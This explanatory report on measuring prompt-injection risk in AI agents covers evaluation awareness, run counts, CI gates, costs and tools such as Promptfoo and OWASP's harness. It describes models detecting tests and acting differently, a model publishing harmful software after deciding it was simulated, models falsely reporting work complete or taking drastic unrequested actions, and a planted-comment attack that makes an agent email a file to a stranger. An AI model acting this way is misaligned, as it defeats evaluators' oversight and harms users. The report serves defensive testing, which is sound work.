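An empty inbox or an odd address may reveal to a model that it is being tested. Researchers have measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in several ways, with results that don't always agree.

One way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which are which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that tested nine frontier models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best results were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* also found that using one fixed set of prompts for every model family could lower the measured AUROC by up to 0.08.

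A model that says it is being tested when asked may not have considered the possibility otherwise. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a sentence asking models to state whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. GPT 5.2 answered "evaluation" in 7 of 10 runs and was unsure in the other three. But the transcripts showed that models treated the added sentence itself as a sign of a test.

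Another way is to search the model's written reasoning for unprompted suspicion. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. Models expressed suspicion in their reasoning in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. These figures cover only episodes with visible reasoning and miss any suspicion the models didn't write down.

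#### Mentioning a test and acting on it

In one *SayDo* episode, the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulated evaluation and included the possibility that refusing was the correct behaviour. The model then carried out the hazardous instruction. A team that counted mentions of testing would classify this run as spoiled by test awareness, although that awareness apparently did not change the model's behaviour.

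There is some evidence that suspicion is connected to safer behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others, and the two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, without one causing the other. *SayDo* itself concludes that awareness doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, likewise found that a model's ability to detect a test can diverge substantially from any change in its behaviour.

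A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse than it otherwise would, as Anthropic's incidents show, though the usual worry is that it will behave better. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its harmful software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An agent that thinks the expense-form test is an exercise might refuse the planted instruction as an obvious trap, or send the file because it assumes that no real person will receive it.

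#### What happens when the test becomes more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on this question. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the tool results for the model under test. They looked for misaligned behaviour in general, such as helping with harmful requests or falsely reporting that work was complete.

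In their main method, the simulating model drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and selects the one that looks most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't distinguish them, it would pick the audit about half the time.

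| Model | Audit judged more realistic: before | Audit judged more realistic: after | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

Voiced suspicion also fell, though GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. Tests of an earlier version of the method on different models showed that voiced suspicion and concerning behaviour can be only loosely linked. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average score for voiced suspicion fell from 24% to 2%, while the score for concerning behaviour rose from 23% to 36%. For Claude Opus 4.7, suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%, but concerning behaviour rose only from 14% to 16%, which is within the noise.

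The more realistic audits also contained different requests, which were longer, less blunt and more gradual, so the changes in behaviour can't all be attributed to the models' beliefs about being tested. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was stated openly in the original audits, but complied when the harm was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the original audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never created the situation that triggered them.

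The researchers' other method is more relevant to a browser test because it changes the agent's software and not the requests. They ran each model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, while the simulating model continued to supply the content. Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic in 21% of comparisons, up from 9%, but the models expressed suspicion about as often as before. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models, most of all for Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The small differences are weak evidence because there were only 24 scenarios, half of them rewordings of the other half.

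Greater realism can also make a model look safer. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite audits of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. A team therefore can't correct for an unrealistic test by assuming its results are too favourable.

#### Does any of this concern prompt injection?

No published study appears to have measured whether evaluation awareness changes how often prompt injection succeeds. The evidence on evaluation awareness comes from alignment audits, robot control and requests to help with crimes, where the person instructing the model usually asks for something questionable. In an injection test, the user's request is harmless and only the planted text is suspect.

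A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, p the attack success rate in the other runs and q the rate when it is suspicious. Then

measured rate = (1 − s)·p + s·q

Suppose p is 30% and q is 10%. If s, the share of runs in which the agent is suspicious, is 6%, the measured rate is 28.8%, and the error hardly matters. If s is 50%, the measured rate is 20%. Counting the runs in which the agent voices suspicion gives only a lower limit for s, so a team that finds few mentions in its logs can't be sure which case applies.

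To test whether artificial details affect the agent's behavior, a team could run the same attack on two versions of the expense-form test. One version would have a .test address and an empty inbox, and the other would have an ordinary domain owned by the team and an inbox with plausible correspondence. If the attack success rates differ over enough runs, at least some of the artificial details affect the agent's behavior, even if the agent never mentions them.

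The agent's remarks can still help the team find those details. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, sorts such remarks by subject. Some are about how the environment runs, such as a clock that advances too slowly or tools that don't really do anything. In others, the agent doubts that the people are real. In the expense-form test, remarks about the environment would point to the mail server or the browser setup, and doubts about the people would point to the invented employee and supplier.

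People can check the pages too. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers planted manipulative pop-ups and offers on shopping websites, and 25 of 29 participants believed these came from the sites themselves. This is good evidence that the additions looked ordinary to shoppers, but weaker evidence about models, which may react to details a shopper would never look at. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that it was in a simulation partly from the security certificates of the sites it visited, which were genuine.

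## How should a team divide its runs among the three?

The right number of runs depends on what the team wants to learn. Showing that an attack rarely works takes fewer runs than detecting that an update has made it work slightly more often. Browser runs cost the most, so the team should save them for questions it can't answer with cheaper runs.

### What zero successes can rule out

Saban found no successful attacks in 140 browser runs and gives a 95% upper bound of 2.60% for the true success rate. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

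upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 140 this gives 2.60%, and for 1,000 runs it gives 0.4%. The tail probability is 2.5% rather than 5% because Saban uses a two-sided interval. A one-sided 95% bound for 140 runs would be 2.1%.

The bound also assumes that the harness would have detected a successful attack. Saban's detector recorded 17 successes in 276 runs against Claude Sonnet 4 and 19 in 276 against GPT-4o, both older models. But these were one-step tasks, and nearly all the successes came from messages telling the agent to stop because its task was already complete, so these results are weak evidence that the detector would catch the theft of a file.

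An attack that works 2% of the time is compatible with Saban's result, and an attacker can try it more than once. In 25 independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

This probability stays below 5% only if the success rate per try is about 0.2% or lower. The team would need roughly 1,800 runs without a success to bring the upper bound on that rate down that far.

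Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent never scrolls down to the comments on the supplier's page, the same comment can fail 25 times in a row. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than 40%.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose attacks succeed against the current agent 2% of the time, and the team wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 6%. A standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

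n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. For 2% and 6%, the result is about 373 runs per version. Detecting a rise to 10% takes only about 135, but detecting a rise to 4% takes about 1,140.

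These runs have to be independent, and running one attack 373 times is not equivalent to running 373 different attacks once each. If one of 20 attack texts always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 5%, but a team that repeats a single text will measure either 0% or 100%, no matter how many times it runs that text.

Survey statisticians use a formula for this problem that also works here. If the team runs each attack m times, n runs contain about as much information as

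n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same attack are no more alike than runs of different attacks, and 1 if each attack either always works or never does. With 37 attacks run 10 times each and ρ at 0.5, the 370 runs are worth about 67. With ρ at 1, they are worth 37.

To estimate an average over many attacks, the team should write more attacks before it repeats any. Repeats are useful for measuring how often one known attack works, for instance before and after a fix. Running the same attacks on the versions before and after the fix also helps, because differences between attacks then largely cancel out.

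A repeated test in Promptfoo may return a saved reply instead of calling the model again. By default, Promptfoo saves replies from model APIs on disk, under a key that includes the provider and the prompt. The team should turn this caching off when it measures a rate.

### Gates that block good software

A gate is a rule in continuous integration that blocks a change if a test fails. Suppose the team runs 50 different attacks once each, and each attack works 2% of the time. A gate that allows no successful attacks will block an unchanged agent with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so developers will soon learn to ignore it.

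Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives sample gates, including one that blocks on any failure and one that blocks when fewer than 95% of tests pass. The table compares both with two looser rules, again assuming the runs are independent.

| Gate | Blocks an unchanged agent (2%) | Blocks a worse agent (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, any success blocks | 64% | 95% |
| 50 runs, pass rate below 95% blocks (3 or more successes) | 8% | 58% |
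| 50 runs, 4 or more successes block | 2% | 35% |
| 150 runs, 7 or more successes block | 3% | 80% |

No 50-run rule does both jobs well. The 150-run rule is reasonable, and it needs fewer than 373 runs because it assumes the old rate is known to be 2%. A team can make that assumption if it has already run the same attacks many times on the same model version.

Software teams often deal with unstable tests by repeating them. The Android Open Source Project's *Automatic test retry* describes two ways to do this. One reruns only the failed tests, which sometimes pass on a second try. The other runs every test several times and marks a test as failed if any of its runs fails.

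The team should retry only runs that crashed, such as those that lost their network connection, and count every completed run, because a failed injection test may mean that the attack worked. If the agent gets three tries and needs to pass only one, it will pass 87.5% of the time against an attack that steals the file half the time. Failing the agent when any of three runs fails would catch this attack 87.5% of the time, but with the 50 rare attacks it would also block an unchanged agent 95% of the time.

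Mock tests don't need this tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as limits on which addresses an agent can reach, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag attacks. If the monitor forbids email outside the company, one message that gets through shows a fault. A test of a fixed rule like this should fail on any violation, while a test of the model's behaviour should set a limit on the failure rate.

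### What the runs cost

The model bill for a set of tests is

cost = runs × steps × tokens per step × price per token

calculated separately for input and output. Tokens are the pieces of words in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A report from the model's release in September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic rolls out second Claude 5.5 model as it builds toward IPO*, gives the same prices, and $4 and $20 for the larger Opus 5.5, which would double every figure below.

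The token counts in this example are assumptions, and a team should replace them with figures from its own logs.

| | Live-model run | Browser run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 20 |
| Input tokens | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Input cost | $0.04 | $0.48 |
| Output cost | $0.015 | $0.08 |
| Cost per run | $0.055 | $0.56 |
| Cost of 373 runs | about $21 | about $209 |

Comparing two versions from scratch takes twice as many runs. Attack-free runs to measure benign completion cost extra, and so does a model judge.

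The cost of a task grows faster than its number of steps, because the agent normally resends the whole conversation at each step. If the first request has 2,500 tokens and every step adds 1,000, a 20-step run uses 240,000 input tokens. A 40-step run uses 880,000, nearly four times as many.

Providers charge less for repeated input if they still have it in a prompt cache. Unlike with Promptfoo's stored replies, the model still produces a new answer. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 Launched* (2026), the price is $2.50 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. In the best case, the 20-step run would write 21,500 tokens and read 218,500, cutting its total cost from $0.56 to about $0.18. Agent code that edits or shortens earlier parts of the conversation will save less.

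The few published costs are similar in size to those above. AgentDojo's 4 to 6 cents per run in 2024 is close to the live-model figure. Saban's automated attacker made 100 browser runs for about $10, or $0.10 each. His agents had at most 10 to 15 steps, and his harness truncated each accessibility tree to 4,000 characters. These limits may explain much of the difference from $0.56.

#### Time, machines and upkeep

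Running time and setup may be a bigger burden than the model bill. GPT-5.4 took about two seconds per action in Saban's tests. At that speed, a 20-step run takes 40 seconds, and 373 runs take about four hours on one machine. If each run takes five minutes, the same set takes 31 hours. Ten machines would cut this to about three hours, but each needs its own copy of the websites, mail server and accounts so that runs don't interfere with each other.

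Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* describes browser automation as 10 to 100 times slower than direct API calls and recommends it only when simpler methods won't work. The tool follows a fixed script of clicks and typing, usually to reach a chat application that has no convenient API. No agent operates the browser, so the range doesn't apply to browser agents, which also spend much of their time waiting for the model.

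Someone also has to keep the tests working. Anthropic lists five changes in Sonnet 5.5 that can break code written for Sonnet 5, including that the Claude API and Google Cloud no longer accept an earlier version of the computer-use tool with this model. A browser harness built on that version would stop working after the upgrade until someone updated it. Teams also have to maintain the websites they build themselves, as Saban's excluded banking task shows.

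### A schedule

A sensible schedule runs each kind of test when something it can detect may have changed.

| When | What to run | What blocks the change or release |
|---|---|---|
| Every software change | Mock tests with the always-obeys and never-obeys scripts | Any unexpected result |
| A change to a prompt, tool or model | 150 live-model runs with different attacks, plus ordinary tasks | 7 or more successes, or a clear fall in benign completion |
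| Every week | The same live-model runs, plus some new attacks | Nothing automatically, but someone investigates a rise |
| Before a release | Several hundred browser runs, some with attacks revised against this agent | A confirmed theft, or a rate above a limit set beforehand |
| After a browser or product update | A smaller set of browser runs, including every attack that once worked | An old attack that works again, or planted text that no longer arrives |

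The limit of seven is for a known baseline of 2%, so a team with a different baseline has to recalculate it. A live-model gate can't guarantee a theft rate of zero, so a team that considers any theft unacceptable should put a strict rule in the monitor and test that rule on every change.

The weekly runs are meant to catch changes in the agent that don't come from the team's code, such as a provider's update to a hosted model or a filter. The team should report results for the fixed attacks and the new ones separately, so that it doesn't mistake stronger attacks for a weaker agent.

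A confirmed theft before release deserves attention even if it happened only once. One success in 373 browser runs is a rate of only 0.3%, but that could still mean many thefts if thousands of people use the agent every day. The team should look at what the attacker obtained, how many users could encounter the attack, and whether a monitor rule would stop it.

Suppose that in a month the team makes 200 software changes, separately changes a prompt, tool or model ten times, and releases once. The ten live-model tests for those prompt, tool or model changes and the four weekly ones total 2,100 runs and cost about $116, not counting the new attacks. The 373 browser runs before the release cost about $209, so more of the money goes to browser runs even though they are a minority of all runs. Running the browser set on all 200 software changes would cost about $42,000 and take over 800 machine-hours,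 even at 40 seconds per run.

### Turning a browser failure into a cheaper test

Suppose that during a browser test, a comment on the supplier's page leads the agent to email the employee's file to the stranger. The team should save the page as the model received it, the conversation so far, the proposed email, the monitor's decision, and all version numbers. It can then build cheaper tests from this record.

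| Test built from the failure | What it still checks | What it no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted model proposes the same email | Whether the monitor blocks it | Whether a real model would propose it |
| A live model receives the saved page text | How often the model proposes the theft | Whether a browser delivers the text, and whether the email leaves |
| The browser opens the saved page again | The whole route for this attack text | Other texts, and changes to the real website |

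The scripted version can run on every software change at almost no cost. It is the best permanent test if the fix was a new rule in the monitor. A fix that changed the prompt needs the live-model version, because the prompt has no effect on a script.

Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* gives a similar example, in which a customer-service agent issues a refund without first confirming who owns the account. The guide keeps its broad search for attacks and adds one small test that fails if the agent calls the refund tool for that order.

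Such a test is easy to understand but narrow. It would pass if the agent refunded a different order or returned the money with another tool. On the expense form, a test that looks only for the stranger's original address would miss data stolen and sent to a different one. A better check would reject any recipient outside the company and look for the dummy file's unique string.

A test that checks the log for a bad action can also pass because the log is incomplete. Promptfoo warns that a narrow filter on the recorded steps can hide evidence from the checks. The team can require the log to show one harmless action, such as opening the supplier's page, and treat the run as invalid if that entry is missing.

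The reduced test also replaces an adaptive attack with a fixed one. Developers may change the prompt until the agent refuses that exact comment, yet learn little about whether it would refuse the next attacker's version. Saving several versions of the comment with the same goal helps, especially if the developers don't see some of them while they work on the fix.

Before the team relies on a cheaper version, it should check that the attack still works in it against the old agent. An attack that works 2% of the time needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing again. Rare attacks also make it harder to show that a fix works. If the attack succeeded in 30% of runs before the fix, 20 runs without a success are convincing, because an ineffective fix would produce that result less than 0.1% of the time. If the attack succeeded in only 2% of runs, an ineffective fix would produce the same result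 67% of the time.

Saved conversations are also hard to reuse with another model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5.5's "thinking blocks", which record its reasoning, are tied to the model and conversation that produced them. To test several models with one saved attack, a team should probably store the page and the user's request separately, then let each model start its own conversation.

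### What two existing tools offer

The project page for the *Agent Security Regression Harness*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes a program that teams could use to check whether changes to an agent have brought back known security failures. Much of the page is in the future tense. The project is in OWASP's Incubator programme, and its first-year plan is a narrow core with scenarios covering subjects such as approval bypass, privilege escalation and mixing data between sessions.

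Version 0.1.0 already does part of this. According to OWASP, it can check recorded runs without calling a model and test a running agent over HTTP or through several common agent frameworks. Its four kinds of check look for forbidden tool calls, a change in the agent's goal, forbidden strings in the record, and messages to outside recipients.

For the expense form, the check on recipients is the most useful. A check that forbids any use of the email tool would flag the required message to the accounts department. The check for forbidden strings searches the whole record, so it could report a leak when the agent has opened the employee's file but sent nothing.

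OWASP also supplies two demonstration agents, a vulnerable one that follows a planted instruction to send an email and a hardened one that doesn't. They serve the same purpose as the always-obeys and never-obeys scripts. But the hardened agent passes without making any tool calls, and the goal check relies on the agent's own statement of its goal. An agent that states the right goal and then does nothing could pass both checks, so a team needs its own measure of whether agents complete their benign tasks.

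The harness also labels the planted text as untrusted. A real web page has no such label. If the agent under test uses the label, the results will be too favourable.

Promptfoo's sample setup runs ordinary tests when someone proposes a change to the prompts or the test configuration, and a security scan every day. A change to the agent's tools wouldn't trigger the ordinary tests unless the team added the relevant files to the list of files that trigger them. The sample commands also fetch the latest version of Promptfoo every time, so an update could change the results. A team that compares rates over several months should use the same version throughout.

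| Function | OWASP harness 0.1.0 | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Scenarios in files, some supplied | Generated attacks, plus the team's own tests |
| Repeating old failures | Saved scenarios | Automatic option for each target |
| Blocking a change | Optional setting | Optional setting and sample scripts |
| Results in JUnit, a common format for CI tools | Not yet available | Available |
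| Finding secrets | Only strings that the team lists | Generated tests for leaked personal data |
| Browser | No built-in support | Scripted steps in Chromium |

Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes the automatic option, which adds attacks that previously succeeded against the same target to the next scan. It reads them from a local database, and the documentation describes sharing between teams as a future feature. A CI machine that starts empty for every run would have no old failures to repeat unless the team restored the database first. Because the added attacks are chosen for having worked before, the scan's success rate isn't comparable with that of a scan made only of new attacks.

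Promptfoo can also record the agent's internal steps and use them to judge the result. When it does, by default it also gives the attacking program a summary of those steps, including which tools the agent called and whether a safeguard stopped it. This makes the search for weaknesses more efficient, but a stranger who posts a comment wouldn't have this information. Promptfoo recommends withholding the summary in a first test from the outside.

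Both tools can let a change through when a test hasn't really run. OWASP's harness never blocks changes by default. With the blocking option on, it blocks a change when the overall result is "fail" or "error", but not when it is "not_run". One of its example scenarios includes a check that doesn't exist yet, and the overall result can be "not_run" even if the other checks pass. One of Promptfoo's sample gates uses only the number of failures, but the results file counts errors separately. If the model's API rejected every call, that gate alone wouldn't block the change. A team should require a minimum number of valid runs.

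### When the browser should come first

A company that makes a browser agent has good reasons to put most of its effort into browser tests. It may buy its model from another company and have little control over how often that model obeys planted text. But it controls how its software reads pages, which sites the agent may visit, when the user has to confirm an action and what the monitor blocks. Live-model tests often leave out or simulate these parts.

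More cheap runs don't correct for a part that the test leaves out. At the prices above, $56 buys 100 browser runs or about 1,000 live-model runs. In the earlier worked example, the model proposed the theft in 30% of the runs where it read the instruction, but the attack succeeded in only 9% of browser runs. The live-model test would typically produce an estimate of 30%, give or take 3 percentage points, and the browser test would produce 9%, give or take 6. The browser estimate is less precise, but it measures the rate that the company's customers face.

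A good simulation has to imitate the product's page conversion, logins and confirmation requests, and the team has to update it whenever the product changes. For a small team, running a few dozen tasks in the real product may be less work.

The strongest objection is that browser tests are slow, which limits how many attacks a team can try and how quickly it can revise them. The team can partly avoid this by first looking for attacks that work on a live model, and by starting most browser runs on the page with the planted text.

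A team should normally base its decision to release a browser agent on the results from real-browser tests. An agent that only reads email through an API has no browser to test, and live-model runs with its real software and a copy of the mail service can cover most of what it does.
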